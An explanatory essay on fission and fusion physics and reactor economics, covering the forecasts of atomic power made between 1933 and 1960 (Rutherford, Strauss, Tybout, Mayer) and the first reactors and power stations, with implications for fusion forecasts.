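# Why fission power did not transform the economy early, and what its history says about fusion forecasts

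## How fission and fusion make electricity, and the steps from experiment to cheap power

Nuclear power uses the energy that binds an atom's nucleus, its dense core. Fission releases some of that energy by splitting a heavy nucleus, such as uranium, while fusion does so by joining two light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen. Fission reactors have made electricity since 1951. No fusion machine has yet sent power to a grid, though several companies promise to do so between 2028 and the early 2030s.

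After the first reactor ran in 1942, many people expected atomic power to transform the economy within a generation or so. It did not, and the reasons help in judging how much to expect of fusion, and how soon. Forecasts of both technologies tend to confuse three questions: when a device will first work, when a plant will be able to compete with other sources of electricity, and how much an economy would change if electricity became cheaper. Physics can largely answer the first question but is much less useful for the other two.

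### The fission chain reaction

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes unstable and splits into two lighter nuclei, releasing two or three neutrons (US Department of Energy). The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass is released as energy. Each split yields about 200 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with roughly one electronvolt for a chemical reaction (Dittmar, *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, 2018). Dittmar, a physicist, is scathing about the prospects of commercial fusion, but his account of the basic physics is orthodox.

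About 80% of that energy goes into the motion of the two fragments. They collide with neighbouring atoms in the fuel and make them vibrate, and this vibration is heat, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in *What is a Chain Reaction?* A coolant carries the heat out of the reactor. The heat makes steam, and from there the plant works like a coal plant, with the steam turning a turbine.

The new neutrons can cause further fissions, and *k* is the average number that each fission causes. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is above one, the reaction grows with every generation of neutrons. If it is exactly one, the reaction runs steadily. Engineers call this state criticality, and *How Nuclear Reactors Work*, a guide from the US power-industry research institute EPRI, describes it as the ideal for a reactor.

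To reach criticality, a reactor mostly needs to avoid wasting neutrons. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so fuel makers for today's light-water reactors raise the share to about 5%. The water around the fuel slows neutrons through collisions with hydrogen nuclei, making them up to several hundred times more likely to cause fission. A larger reactor also loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. Operators then hold *k* at one with materials that absorb neutrons. They have time to do this because a small fraction of the neutrons emerges milliseconds to minutes after fission.

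Enough uranium in the right arrangement will sustain a fission reaction by itself, without high temperature or energy from outside. Enrico Fermi's first reactor in Chicago ran at half a watt, by Dittmar's account, while a modern reactor that delivers a gigawatt of electricity splits some 10²⁰ nuclei every second. The nuclear reaction is the same in both, but the gigawatt plant also needs materials that survive years of radiation and a way to carry off the heat, and these make it expensive.

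### Why fusion is harder to start

Most fusion projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei merge, they form helium and a free neutron:

deuterium + tritium → helium (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

In fusion too, the products weigh less than the ingredients, and the lost mass becomes energy (Department of Energy, *DOE Explains...Fusion Reactions*). Both nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, and the fuel must therefore be very hot. *Fusion Basics* (2023), from US ITER, the American office of the international fusion experiment ITER, gives the useful temperature as about 100 million °C, more than six times the temperature of the Sun's interior. At such temperatures electrons separate from nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. Physicists prefer deuterium and tritium because other fuels need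 still higher temperatures.

A hot plasma constantly loses heat through radiation and escaping particles. If the heating falters, the plasma cools and the reaction stops within moments. Engineers therefore have to work to sustain a fusion reaction, unlike a fission reaction, which readily runs on its own and has to be restrained.

There are two main approaches to fusion. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, holds thin plasma in magnetic fields. Inertial confinement crushes a fuel pellet so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, called magnetic fusion "low and slow" and her laboratory's laser method "hot and fast". Livermore's laser beams enter a small metal can and turn into X-rays, which blast off the outside of a fuel capsule and drive the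 rest inward. The physicist who proposed the scheme in the 1960s thought about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, but the experiment that finally succeeded used two million.

Deuterium-tritium fusion produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. Magnetic fields can hold the charged helium nucleus in the plasma, where its energy helps keep the plasma hot. The neutron carries about 80% of the energy and has no charge, so it escapes into the surrounding walls and heats them. In a power plant, that heat would raise steam for a turbine, as ITER's *Fusion Energy* describes. General Atomics, an American company, told Power Magazine that its planned fusion plant would look much like existing thermal plants.

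Getting the heat out of a fusion reactor is harder than in fission. In a fission reactor, the coolant runs right alongside the hot fuel. Anything that touched a fusion plasma would quench it, so the coolant can only collect heat from the walls. The walls must also produce tritium fuel, which hardly exists in nature and decays with a half-life of about 12 years. Tritium forms when neutrons strike lithium, but the Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Fuel* treats making it at the rate a power plant would need as still under research.

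A few designs avoid the steam turbine. Fusing deuterium with helium-3, or ordinary hydrogen with boron, releases nearly all the energy in charged particles, which a machine could in principle convert directly into electricity. That might raise conversion efficiency from about 40% to over 80%, according to *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021), a standard compilation of fusion results. But these fuels need a much hotter plasma, which is also harder to confine.

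### The Lawson condition and two kinds of breakeven

In 1955 John Lawson, a young engineer in the British programme, worked out how hot and dense fusion fuel has to be, and for how long. According to ITER's *Lawson's magic formula*, he wanted to check for himself whether his colleagues' optimism was justified.

His argument, in the extended form that Wurzel and Hsu give, is a heat budget. Let *n* be the density of the plasma and *T* its temperature. Let *τ* be the energy confinement time, which measures how slowly heat leaks out, much as one might rate the insulation of a house. Fusion needs pairs of nuclei to meet, so the heating from helium grows with the square of density; call it *n²H*, where *H* depends only on temperature. Radiation losses also grow with the square of density, as *n²R*. Leakage is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the confinement time, or 3*nT/τ*. A plasma that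 heats itself must satisfy

*n²H* = *n²R* + 3*nT/τ*, which rearranges to *nτ* = 3*T*/(*H* − *R*)

The required product of density and confinement time depends on temperature. Multiplying this product by temperature gives the "triple product", the usual single measure of progress. For deuterium and tritium, the lowest triple product at which the plasma sustains itself, a state called ignition, is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV, or about 160 million °C. Producing as much fusion power as the outside heating supplies takes about a sixth of that triple product. Real plasmas need more than these ideal figures because they are uneven and contain impurities.

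The denser a fusion plasma is, the less time it needs to hold its heat. A tokamak plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre would need to hold its heat for about two seconds. A laser-driven pellet holds together for only around a ten-billionth of a second, so it has to be billions of times denser. But in this simple model, neither higher density nor better insulation can compensate for a temperature below 4.3 keV, about 50 million °C, because radiation then removes heat faster than fusion supplies it.

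An announced triple product can make an experiment seem closer to breakeven than it is. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories passed a triple product of 10²¹, which looks like breakeven on a simple chart, but its fuel had reached only 2.6 keV. Wurzel and Hsu also warn that advocates of a design sometimes use the length of the pulse in place of the energy confinement time, which makes the result look better than it is.

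Scientific gain, *Q*, is the ratio of the fusion energy released to the energy delivered to the fuel. Scientific breakeven is *Q* = 1. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that Livermore's National Ignition Facility first passed breakeven in December 2022, with a gain of 1.5, and had reached 4.13 by April 2025. These gains are calculated from the laser energy that arrives at the target. Producing the laser light took at least a hundred times as much energy in electricity.

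A fusion plant reaches engineering breakeven when it makes as much electricity as it uses to run itself. Let *a* be the share of heat that the plant turns into electricity, and *b* the share of the heating system's electricity that reaches the fuel as heat. For each unit of electricity used for heating, *b* units reach the fuel and fusion releases another *bQ*. All of this energy ends up as heat, from which the plant makes *ab*(*Q* + 1) units of electricity. At breakeven, this equals one. With a steam cycle at 40% efficiency and the 70% heating efficiency that Wurzel and Hsu consider typical of magnetic machines, the plant needs a *Q* of about 2.6. With the same steam cycle and a laser at 10% efficiency, it needs 24. For a plant with a useful surplus to sell, Wurzel and Hsu suggest a *Q* of at least 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for lasers.

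By the same formula, a machine could produce net electricity with a *Q* of only 0.5 if it recovered 95% of all the energy that leaves the plasma and fed it back at 90% efficiency. Those efficiencies are assumptions, but a company that expected to reach them could aim for net electricity without first reaching scientific breakeven.

### From a working device to a richer country

A technology that works in a laboratory still has several steps ahead of it:

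1. **First demonstration.** A device shows the physical effect, whatever it costs and however briefly it runs.
2. **First electricity.** A device turns some of the energy into current, even if the site consumes more than it makes.
3. **Demonstration plant.** A plant sends electricity to the grid to show that the design works, without having to make a profit.
4. **Competitive plant.** A buyer would choose the plant on cost over the alternatives, without special support.
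5. **Large share of supply.** Enough plants run to provide a substantial part of a country's electricity.
6. **Measurable effect on national income.** Electricity becomes so much cheaper or more plentiful that the economy as a whole is noticeably larger.

Fission started from a stronger position than fusion holds today. The natural counterpart of the 2022 laser shot is Fermi's reactor, since each was the first of its kind to give back more energy than it took in. But Fermi's reactor needed no energy delivered to its fuel, and operators could keep it running. The laser shot was over in an instant, and the next one needed a new target and another full charge of the laser.

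The last step is for cheaper electricity to raise national income. The gain is roughly the share of national income spent on electricity multiplied by the proportional fall in price. If a country spent 2% of its income on electricity and the price halved, income would rise by about 1%. Larger gains have to come from new uses that cheap power makes possible, and these take time and their own investment.

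### What decides the price

Cost enters at the fourth step, and four measures of it are commonly used. *Overnight construction cost* is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. It is useful for comparing designs, but builders borrow for years before they sell any electricity. As a fraction of the overnight cost, the interest is roughly half the yearly rate multiplied by the years of construction. At 7%, it adds a little over a fifth to the cost of a six-year project and over two-fifths to that of a twelve-year project.

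A plant's *capacity factor* is the electricity it produces in a year divided by what it would produce at full power all year. *Levelized cost* is the average cost of a unit of electricity over the plant's life, counting construction, financing, operation and fuel.

If a plant costs $6,000 per kilowatt, including interest, and its owners must pay lenders and shareholders 10% of that each year, each kilowatt has to earn $600 a year to cover those payments. At a capacity factor of 90%, each kilowatt produces 7.9 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so capital alone costs about $76 per MWh. At 60%, it produces 5.3 MWh, and the capital cost rises to about $114 per MWh. Financing terms matter nearly as much. A 7% loan repaid over 30 years would require yearly payments of about 8%, which would lower the capital cost at a 90% capacity factor to about $61 per MWh.

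A half-inch uranium pellet can yield as much energy as a ton of coal, according to Argonne National Laboratory (2022), and a gram of deuterium-tritium fuel matches about 2,400 gallons of oil. Figures like these have long led people to hope for very cheap power. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 56 earlier sources on fusion costs, uses fuel costs of between 2 cents and $1.11 per MWh. Fuel would therefore add at most about a dollar to the example plant's $76 or $114, so electricity from an expensive plant would still be expensive even if the fuel were free. Idle time is also costly because the payments on the plant continue, whereas a gas plant that shuts down at least stops buying gas.

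The physics of fusion affects this calculation through the power a plant uses to run itself and the time it spends shut down for repairs. Suppose a fusion plant costs $4,500 for each kilowatt it generates. If it uses a quarter of its output to run itself, it costs $6,000 for each kilowatt it can sell. If it uses half, which is still well past engineering breakeven, it costs $9,000, and capital comes to $114 per MWh even at a 90% capacity factor. Neutrons also damage the walls, and the plant sells no electricity while it is shut down to replace parts, which lowers its capacity factor. ITER lists both durable materials and repair by remote handling among the unsolved problems.

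Costs can fall with experience. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which unit cost drops each time cumulative output doubles. If the first plant costs *C* and the learning rate is *x*, the plant that completes *d* doublings costs *C*(1 − *x*)^*d*. At a 20% learning rate, the cost halves by about the ninth plant. At 10%, it halves by about the 96th. The rate can also be negative, which means that later plants cost more. Böhnlein and colleagues therefore separate "first-of-a-kind" from "nth-of-a-kind" costs, and a quoted price means little without knowing which it is. Because these savings depend on how many units are built, a technology with large units that are slow to build may take decades to achieve the savings that a factory product achieves in a few years.

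## 1933–1960: What scientists, officials and economists expected of atomic power

Predictions about atomic power were at first too pessimistic and later too optimistic. In 1933 the leading nuclear physicist dismissed the prospect of useful energy from the atom, but a reactor was running nine years later. After 1945 other eminent people expected competitive atomic electricity within a few years, but it took much longer. Economists who studied the subject were more cautious, mainly because they asked what atomic power would replace and at what cost.

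### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion on transmutation at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report, quotes his warning to people who hoped for power from this source that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The Times carried a fuller version the next day, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Rutherford accepted that a single collision might release much more energy than the incoming proton had carried, but he saw no prospect of a gain on average and called the process "very poor and inefficient".

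He was right about the experiments under discussion. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons at light elements such as lithium. A proton could split a lithium nucleus into two helium nuclei and release a good deal of energy, but nearly all the protons missed, and the experimenters had to supply energy to every one. If a hit released 25 times the energy of one proton, and one proton in a million hit, the beam would return 25 millionths of the energy it consumed.

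Rutherford's objection holds for single reactions, as Europhysics News (2011) points out, but not for a chain reaction, which supplies its own projectiles. The neutron made this possible because it has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. The Nature report of Rutherford's talk already predicted that the neutron would become a powerful research tool. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the "moonshine" remark annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of a neutron chain reaction later that year. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium where they had expected heavier elements, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as the splitting of uranium.

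The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might open a way to atomic energy and deliberately played it down because he feared a terrible new weapon. Backreaction reports this suggestion, but the accounts of the talk don't establish his motives. His technical argument was good enough to explain the remark without a hidden purpose, although his evidence counted only against proton beams and he applied it to anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms.

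### The promises of 1945

By the end of the Second World War reactors had been running for almost three years, but it was still unclear when one could produce electricity at a price a utility would pay. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, told a national radio audience in 1945 that profitable power from reactors should be possible "in the near future". He saw no real shortage of fuel to hold it back.

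That same year the National Association of Manufacturers assembled a panel of experts. Its moderator, the Harvard president James Conant, asked how long it would take to develop an atomic plant that could compete with coal. A professor of nuclear physics answered three to ten years, and the president of the chemical company DuPont agreed. Other panelists said 15 to 25 years. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian tell both stories in *Light Water* (1978), their history of the reactor market. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* reproduces the passage.

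Conant had asked for the date of a competitive plant, so his panel's shorter estimates amount to forecasts of 1948 to 1955, and its longer ones to forecasts of 1960 to 1970. The shorter estimates were wrong. In *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, a 1957 paper for Congress, the economist Richard Tybout still expected power from every American nuclear plant due before 1960 to cost more than power from a new conventional plant. A nuclear physicist in 1945 could say with authority whether a reactor would run, but had much less basis for estimating the price of a plant that nobody had designed.

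Bupp and Derian present these statements as promises of cheap electricity. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, objects that the speakers promised only that atomic power would compete with coal. The objection is fair, and it matters more than the blog suggests. A power source that costs the same as coal saves the country no money, so competitive plants would not by themselves have made anyone much richer, even if they had arrived in 1948.

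### "Too cheap to meter"

One official who did predict cheap power was Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was in charge of American nuclear research for both weapons and electricity. He told science writers in a 1954 speech that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also expected an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives.

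People have argued ever since about whether Strauss meant fission or fusion. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained that the phrase had plagued the industry from its early days and said Strauss had meant fusion. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an earlier trade body, made the fullest case for that reading in 1980, citing a biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son. Strauss was keen on the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, but it was secret in 1954, so on this account he could not name the source of the power.

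Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, searched Strauss's papers for evidence that "too cheap to meter" referred to fusion and found none. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the fission programme, including the planned Shippingport power station, and the speech itself focused on the discovery of fission and the economics of fission power. A few days later, on the radio programme Meet the Press, reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about "commercial power from atomic piles", meaning reactors. He replied that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to meter, just as people had water, and that the day might be "close at hand". This exchange is hard to reconcile with the fusion reading, since the reporters had asked about reactors and Strauss repeated his forecast. When he disclosed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called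 fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Strauss told the science writers that a serious governmental body should not make predictions, but that he felt free to make some as a private person. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that nobody had taken the statement very seriously. But William Laurence, the New York Times science reporter, seems to have taken it seriously. He wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would become so cheap that only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete with it.

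Laurence had confused the price of the fuel with the price of the electricity, and the power companies saw the mistake at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called "too cheap to meter" a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a delusion and worried that utilities would find it harder to explain their charges. Natelson (2012), in a letter defending Strauss titled *Thoughts on concentrated solar power*, says the industry had known since 1953 that competing with fossil fuels would be difficult.

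Natelson also says that an unmetered service need not be cheap, and gives New York City's water before 1985 as an example. Unmetered service would suit nuclear power fairly well, because most of a plant's costs stay the same however much it produces. A utility could in principle charge each household a flat fee, though that fee might still be large.

### What the economists calculated

Economists had begun studying the question well before Strauss's speech. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), a paper in the American Economic Review, examined how the cost of atomic energy would compare with that of other sources and what effects its use would have. Industry might use a reactor's heat directly, but the paper treated electricity as the most likely first important use.

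Isard (1948) took the same approach in *Some Economic Implications of Atomic Energy*. He discussed the inadequacy of the available data, compared two estimates of the cost of atomic power with the cost of conventional plants, and then considered the effects on national output, household consumption and the location of industry. Location interested economists because nuclear fuel weighs so little. By Tybout's figures, one pound of fissionable uranium contains as much heat as 1,260 tons of coal, so industries that needed a lot of power might no longer have to stay near a coalfield or a waterfall.

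The Cowles Commission, a group of economists at the University of Chicago, produced the largest of the early studies, *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (1950). In it, Schurr and Marschak examined heavy users of energy one industry at a time, including aluminium, steel, glass, cement and fertilizer, as well as home heating. Herbert Simon wrote the chapter on how atomic power would affect national and regional economies.

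*Atomic Power and Economic Development* (1949) responded to the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who had written about what atomic power would do for the American and Russian economies and had complained that social scientists neglected the subject. The paper conceded that economists did not understand regional development well enough to judge the effects. They could estimate what a cheaper fuel would save, but had no reliable way to predict what people might build because of it.

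By 1957 forecasters had designs and contracts to work from. Two papers in a congressional study of federal spending and economic growth, Tybout's and one by Karl Mayer, show most clearly what informed people then expected. Both use the mill, which is a tenth of a cent, so one mill per kilowatt-hour equals $1 per MWh. American prices have risen more than tenfold since then, so $7 in 1957 is equivalent to more than $70 now.

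Mayer, in *Federal Expenditure Policy for Economic Growth and Stability*, broke down the cost of power from a plant of 100 to 150 MW built in the 1960s:

| Item | Dollars per MWh |
|---|---|
| Plant | 6.0 |
| Operation and maintenance | 1.0 |
| Uranium consumed | 1.0 |
| Making the fuel elements | 1.5 |
| Reprocessing the spent fuel | 2.0 |
| Interest on the stock of fuel | 0.5 |
| Gross cost | 12.0 |
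| Credit for plutonium produced | −2.0 |
| Net cost | 10.0 |

The plant accounts for half of the gross cost, even though Mayer assumed it would cost only about $200 per kilowatt. The uranium accounts for a twelfth. Even with free uranium, the power would have cost $9 per MWh, compared with the $7 Mayer took as the price of conventional power. He had also surveyed leading power executives in the southern states, who told him they would install nuclear plants only when they cost no more than conventional ones. On economic grounds alone, he expected nuclear power to grow very slowly before 1970, and he thought it would be very difficult to show that the United States had any economic need for it.

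Tybout put the cost of atomic power at $7 to $10 per MWh. He calculated that uranium metal, at $18.10 a pound, would add only about two cents per MWh, assuming that reactors would eventually extract energy from a third of the metal by turning some of it into new fuel. Even if the price of uranium rose a hundredfold, it would add less than $2 per MWh. The fuel would be abundant and nearly free, as the enthusiasts had said, but the power would still be no cheaper than power from coal. New coal plants in Illinois were producing electricity for $7.20 per MWh and those in Michigan for $6.25.

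Tybout also noticed that the official cost forecasts rested on optimistic assumptions. W. Kenneth Davis and Louis Roddis, who ran reactor development at the AEC, had assumed that nuclear plants would run at 70% to 80% of capacity. Tybout thought 55% quite possible over a plant's lifetime, which would raise the cost of each unit of electricity by about 20%. The AEC's first five experimental power reactors were heading for costs between 36% and 89% above their original estimates. None was built as a commercial plant, but the overruns were an early sign of how hard reactor costs were to estimate.

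The growth forecasts were also optimistic. Davis had predicted in 1955 that reactors would soon make up a large part of new generating capacity. He openly based this on an expected bandwagon, with utilities adopting the technology because others were doing so. Tybout preferred the forecast of the McKinney panel, a group of experts who had reported to Congress in January 1956. The panel expected reactors to supply 14% of new capacity in 1970 and 44% in 1975. Tybout acknowledged that even this forecast rested partly on lower nuclear costs than Davis and Roddis were giving a year later, but he still used it. He concluded that nuclear energy would meet about 5% of American energy needs in 1975 and 10% to 20% in 2000.

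These shares are modest because a reactor could not do most of what coal and oil did. A family house needed a heating plant of about 25 kilowatts, while the reactors that looked economic were thousands of times larger. Schurr and Marschak had found that district heating from a central plant made sense only in cold cities with around 10,000 people per square mile. The need for radiation shielding ruled out cars. Tybout thought nuclear energy could cover at most a quarter to a third of the country's needs unless Americans changed how they lived, for example by moving into denser cities or running electric lines above the main highways.

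These estimates also included the possible cost of accidents. A team of experts had told the AEC that a large reactor accident might, at worst, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Those willing to guess the odds of a major accident put them between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Insurance for a 134 MW plant would cost about 54 cents per MWh, compared with 15 cents for conventional cover alone. The difference was too small to affect the case for nuclear power, but private insurers would not cover the largest losses, and Congress had agreed to make the government liable for up to $500 million.

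This left the question of why the government was in such a hurry. Tybout estimated that it had spent or committed $500 million to $600 million on civilian reactor research and was also paying reactor owners well above the fuel value for their plutonium, a subsidy of about $2 per MWh. He judged that American coal could supply the power stations for the rest of the century, and that the country could have taken one or more decades to perfect the technology. The "peaceful atom" had become a symbol in the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and he left others to judge whether foreign policy justified moving faster.

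### How much cheaper power could add to national income

Cheaper electricity raises national income by a fraction of roughly *s* × *c*, where *s* is the share of income spent on electricity and *c* is the fraction by which its cost falls. Income rises because the country can use the labour, equipment and fuel it saves for something else.

People will also use more electricity when it is cheaper, which adds a little to the gain. If a 1% fall in price raises use by *e*%, the gain is roughly *sc*(1 + *ec*/2). With *s* at 2%, *e* at one and the price halved, the country gains 1.25% of its income, compared with 1% if use does not change.

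The same formula applies to the utilities' point about fuel. If electricity takes 2% of national income, generation accounts for half of that (wires, meters and offices take the rest), and fuel is a third of the cost of generation, then free fuel would save the country 2% × ½ × ⅓, or about 0.3% of its income. If the power stations also cost nothing to build or run, the saving would be 1%.

Those shares are assumptions, but figures from the 1950s are close to them. American utilities had about 116 million kilowatts of capacity in 1955. At the 50% capacity factor Tybout used for conventional plants, they would have generated about 510 million MWh, which would have cost $3.6 billion at $7 per MWh. Income per head had been $1,857 in 1952, or about $300 billion for a country of some 165 million people, so generation took a little over 1% of income. A conventional plant cost $135 per kilowatt.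 At the 13.5% yearly capital charge Mayer used, the plant would account for about $4.20 of the $7, leaving less than $3 for fuel, wages and upkeep together.

Nobody seriously expected power stations to cost nothing. Tybout's forecast implies that reactors would generate about a fifth of American electricity in 1975. If that power had been 20% cheaper than coal power, the country would have gained 0.04% of its income (1% × ⅕ × ⅕). At the costs in Mayer's table, the country would have lost slightly by building reactors.

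The gain would also come only once, because cheaper power raises the level of income but doesn't make the economy grow faster afterward. Tybout took 2.5% a year as normal growth for the United States. At that rate, national income would rise by 1%, the gain from free generation, in about five months.

Western Europe and Japan had more to gain from reactors than the United States did. Coal cost nearly twice as much to mine in Western Europe as in North America, and Japan paid about twice the American price for delivered coal. If generation took 2% of a country's income and reactors cut that cost by a third, income would rise by about 0.7%. The larger potential gain helps explain why Euratom, the atomic energy community of six European countries, announced it would need 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1967, when the United States was expected to have 5.4 million. France later got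 most of its electricity from reactors, so its experience offers a test of this reasoning.

### The argument from new uses

The calculation has a serious weakness because it measures only what people save on things they already do, plus some extra consumption of the same kind, whereas the great energy changes of the past mattered because they made new industries and ways of working possible. Sam Schurr, by then at the research institute Resources for the Future, made this point in 1960 in the introduction to *Energy in the American Economy*, which the institute has republished in part. Coal replaced wood, but it was also plentiful enough to support a large iron and steel industry, which made railways possible, and it then fuelled the locomotives. Oil led to the car. Electric motors let manufacturers power each machine separately instead of driving them all by belts from one engine, so they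 could rearrange the whole factory.

The formula gives an upper limit on the benefit only if the new energy source does the same jobs as the old one. Someone applying it to electric motors in 1890 would have counted the coal they saved and missed nearly everything important about them.

Energy use also seemed to be tied to wealth. Tybout noted that American income grew 3.8-fold between 1900 and 1950 while energy use grew 3.5-fold, and that among 42 countries the richer ones used far more energy than the poorer ones. This is weaker evidence than Schurr's examples. Rich people buy more of most things, including fuel, so the correlation does not show what a cheaper fuel would do for a country that already had plenty.

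Schurr did not expect atomic power to repeat the history of coal and oil any time soon. In 1960 its main peaceful use appeared to be replacing other fuels in power stations, and he doubted that even this would be economic on a large scale in the United States by 1975. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal plant, so it could open up new uses only if it were much cheaper or reached places where other power was scarce. Because generation made up half of the bill, even free generation would only halve the price to the customer.

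Atomic power's advantage in remote places was smaller than it seemed, because nuclear plants of about 10 MW produced power at two or three times the unit cost of large ones, and poorer countries mostly needed small amounts of power in many places. India's first five-year plan provided for an 800% increase in diesel engines for pumping water on farms, even though the country had to import the fuel. Tybout thought that poorer countries should take a particular interest in solar energy, which works at any size.

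The main difference between the reactor and the inventions in Schurr's history may be size. A workshop could buy a single electric motor and a family could buy a single car, so millions of people could find uses that no planner had thought of. Anyone buying a reactor had to start with a large plant and customers for all its output.

### Submarines, ships, aircraft and excavation

Reactors suited some jobs better than any other source of energy, and those jobs are the best test of whether Schurr's argument could apply to atomic power. Submarines were the clearest success. A reactor needs no air and can run for a very long time on one load of fuel, so a nuclear submarine can stay under water far longer than a diesel one. The US Navy's first, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the Navy's reactor programme, reported that the Nautilus's reactor had cost about seven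 times as much as an oil-fired plant of the same power. The Navy paid this because no other engine could do the job. This was a new use in Schurr's full sense, but its value was military, and it did not make goods cheaper or more plentiful.

Merchant ships could burn oil, so the extra cost mattered. Rickover estimated that nuclear fuel for a commercial surface ship would cost about 50 times as much as oil for the same power, and he hoped to cut this to 15 or 20 times within five years. Tybout called nuclear merchant ships hopelessly expensive for the foreseeable future. Congress had authorized one anyway in 1956. The Savannah entered service in 1962, cost more to run than ordinary ships and was out of service within a decade. Nuclear power suited icebreakers better, though the world needs only a handful of them. The Soviet Union put the Lenin to work in 1959, and its ability to sail for months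 without refuelling justified the extra cost in the Arctic, far from any fuel depot.

The Air Force hoped for a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. The obstacle was weight, because even a small reactor might need several feet of concrete shielding to protect the people near it. The United States worked on the idea for about 15 years and spent around $1 billion, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power when President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961.

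Excavation with nuclear explosives came closest to the pattern of the railways, since it might have allowed engineers to dig canals and harbours that nobody could otherwise afford. The AEC set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop the idea. Its 1962 Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater some 100 metres deep, but it also spread fallout across a wide area. The following year the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which would have been hard to avoid when digging a large canal. The AEC's successor closed the programme in 1977, before it had dug any canal or harbour.

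## 1942–1960: The first reactors and the first power stations

The first electricity from a reactor came nine years after the first chain reaction, and a full-size American nuclear power station came about fifteen years after it. Nuclear power could not compete with coal at either point. The people in charge generally knew this, and many of them wanted reactors for bombs or submarines anyway.

The table gives the date each machine first produced electricity, except for the Chicago pile, where it gives the date of the first chain reaction. Costs are in the dollars of the time.

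| Machine | Date | Output | Purpose | Who paid | Cost of power per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | 2 December 1942 | Up to 200 W of heat | To prove the chain reaction, as a step towards plutonium | US bomb programme | Made no electricity |
| EBR-I, Idaho | 20 December 1951 | About 100 kW | To test the breeder reactor | AEC | Sold no electricity |
| Obninsk, Soviet Union | June 1954 | 5 MW | To show that a reactor could supply a grid | Soviet state | No reliable figure |
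| Calder Hall, England | August 1956 | Eventually 240 MW from four reactors | Plutonium for weapons, and electricity | British state | Above coal |
| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | December 1957 | 60 MW | To demonstrate a civilian plant | Mostly the AEC, partly a local utility | Up to $65, against $4 for local coal power |
| Dresden 1, Illinois | 1960 | 207 MW | Commercial supply and experience | A group of private companies | Two to three times conventional power, by a 1955 AEC estimate for plants of this generation |
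| Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | 1960 | 175 MW | Commercial supply and experience | New England utilities, with AEC help | The same estimate applies |

### From a pile to a power station

Fermi's pile was a stack of uranium and graphite that started at half a watt and later reached about 200 W. Much larger reactors followed quickly because the Army wanted plutonium. A 1 MW pilot plant started at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November 1943, and a 200 MW reactor at Hanford, Washington, in September 1944. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Power Development* reports that workers finished the Hanford reactor in about 15 months, although nobody had built anything like it before.

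A 60 MW power station such as Shippingport needs 200 MW of heat if it turns 30% of that heat into electricity. Hanford already produced about that much heat in 1944, 13 years before Shippingport, but its temperature was too low for it to be of much use. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If cooling water leaves a reactor at 80 °C and the surroundings are at 15 °C, the limit is 18%, compared with 48% if the water leaves at 280 °C. Real plants fall well short of these limits, so a cool reactor would make very little electricity for its size.

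What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* explains that the designers of the plutonium reactors regarded heat as a nuisance and kept the fuel cool. During the war, they did this because fuel that ran cool was easier to make and the Army was in a hurry. Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor* also suggests a political motive, which may have mattered after the war: private power companies would have objected to government reactors that sold electricity.

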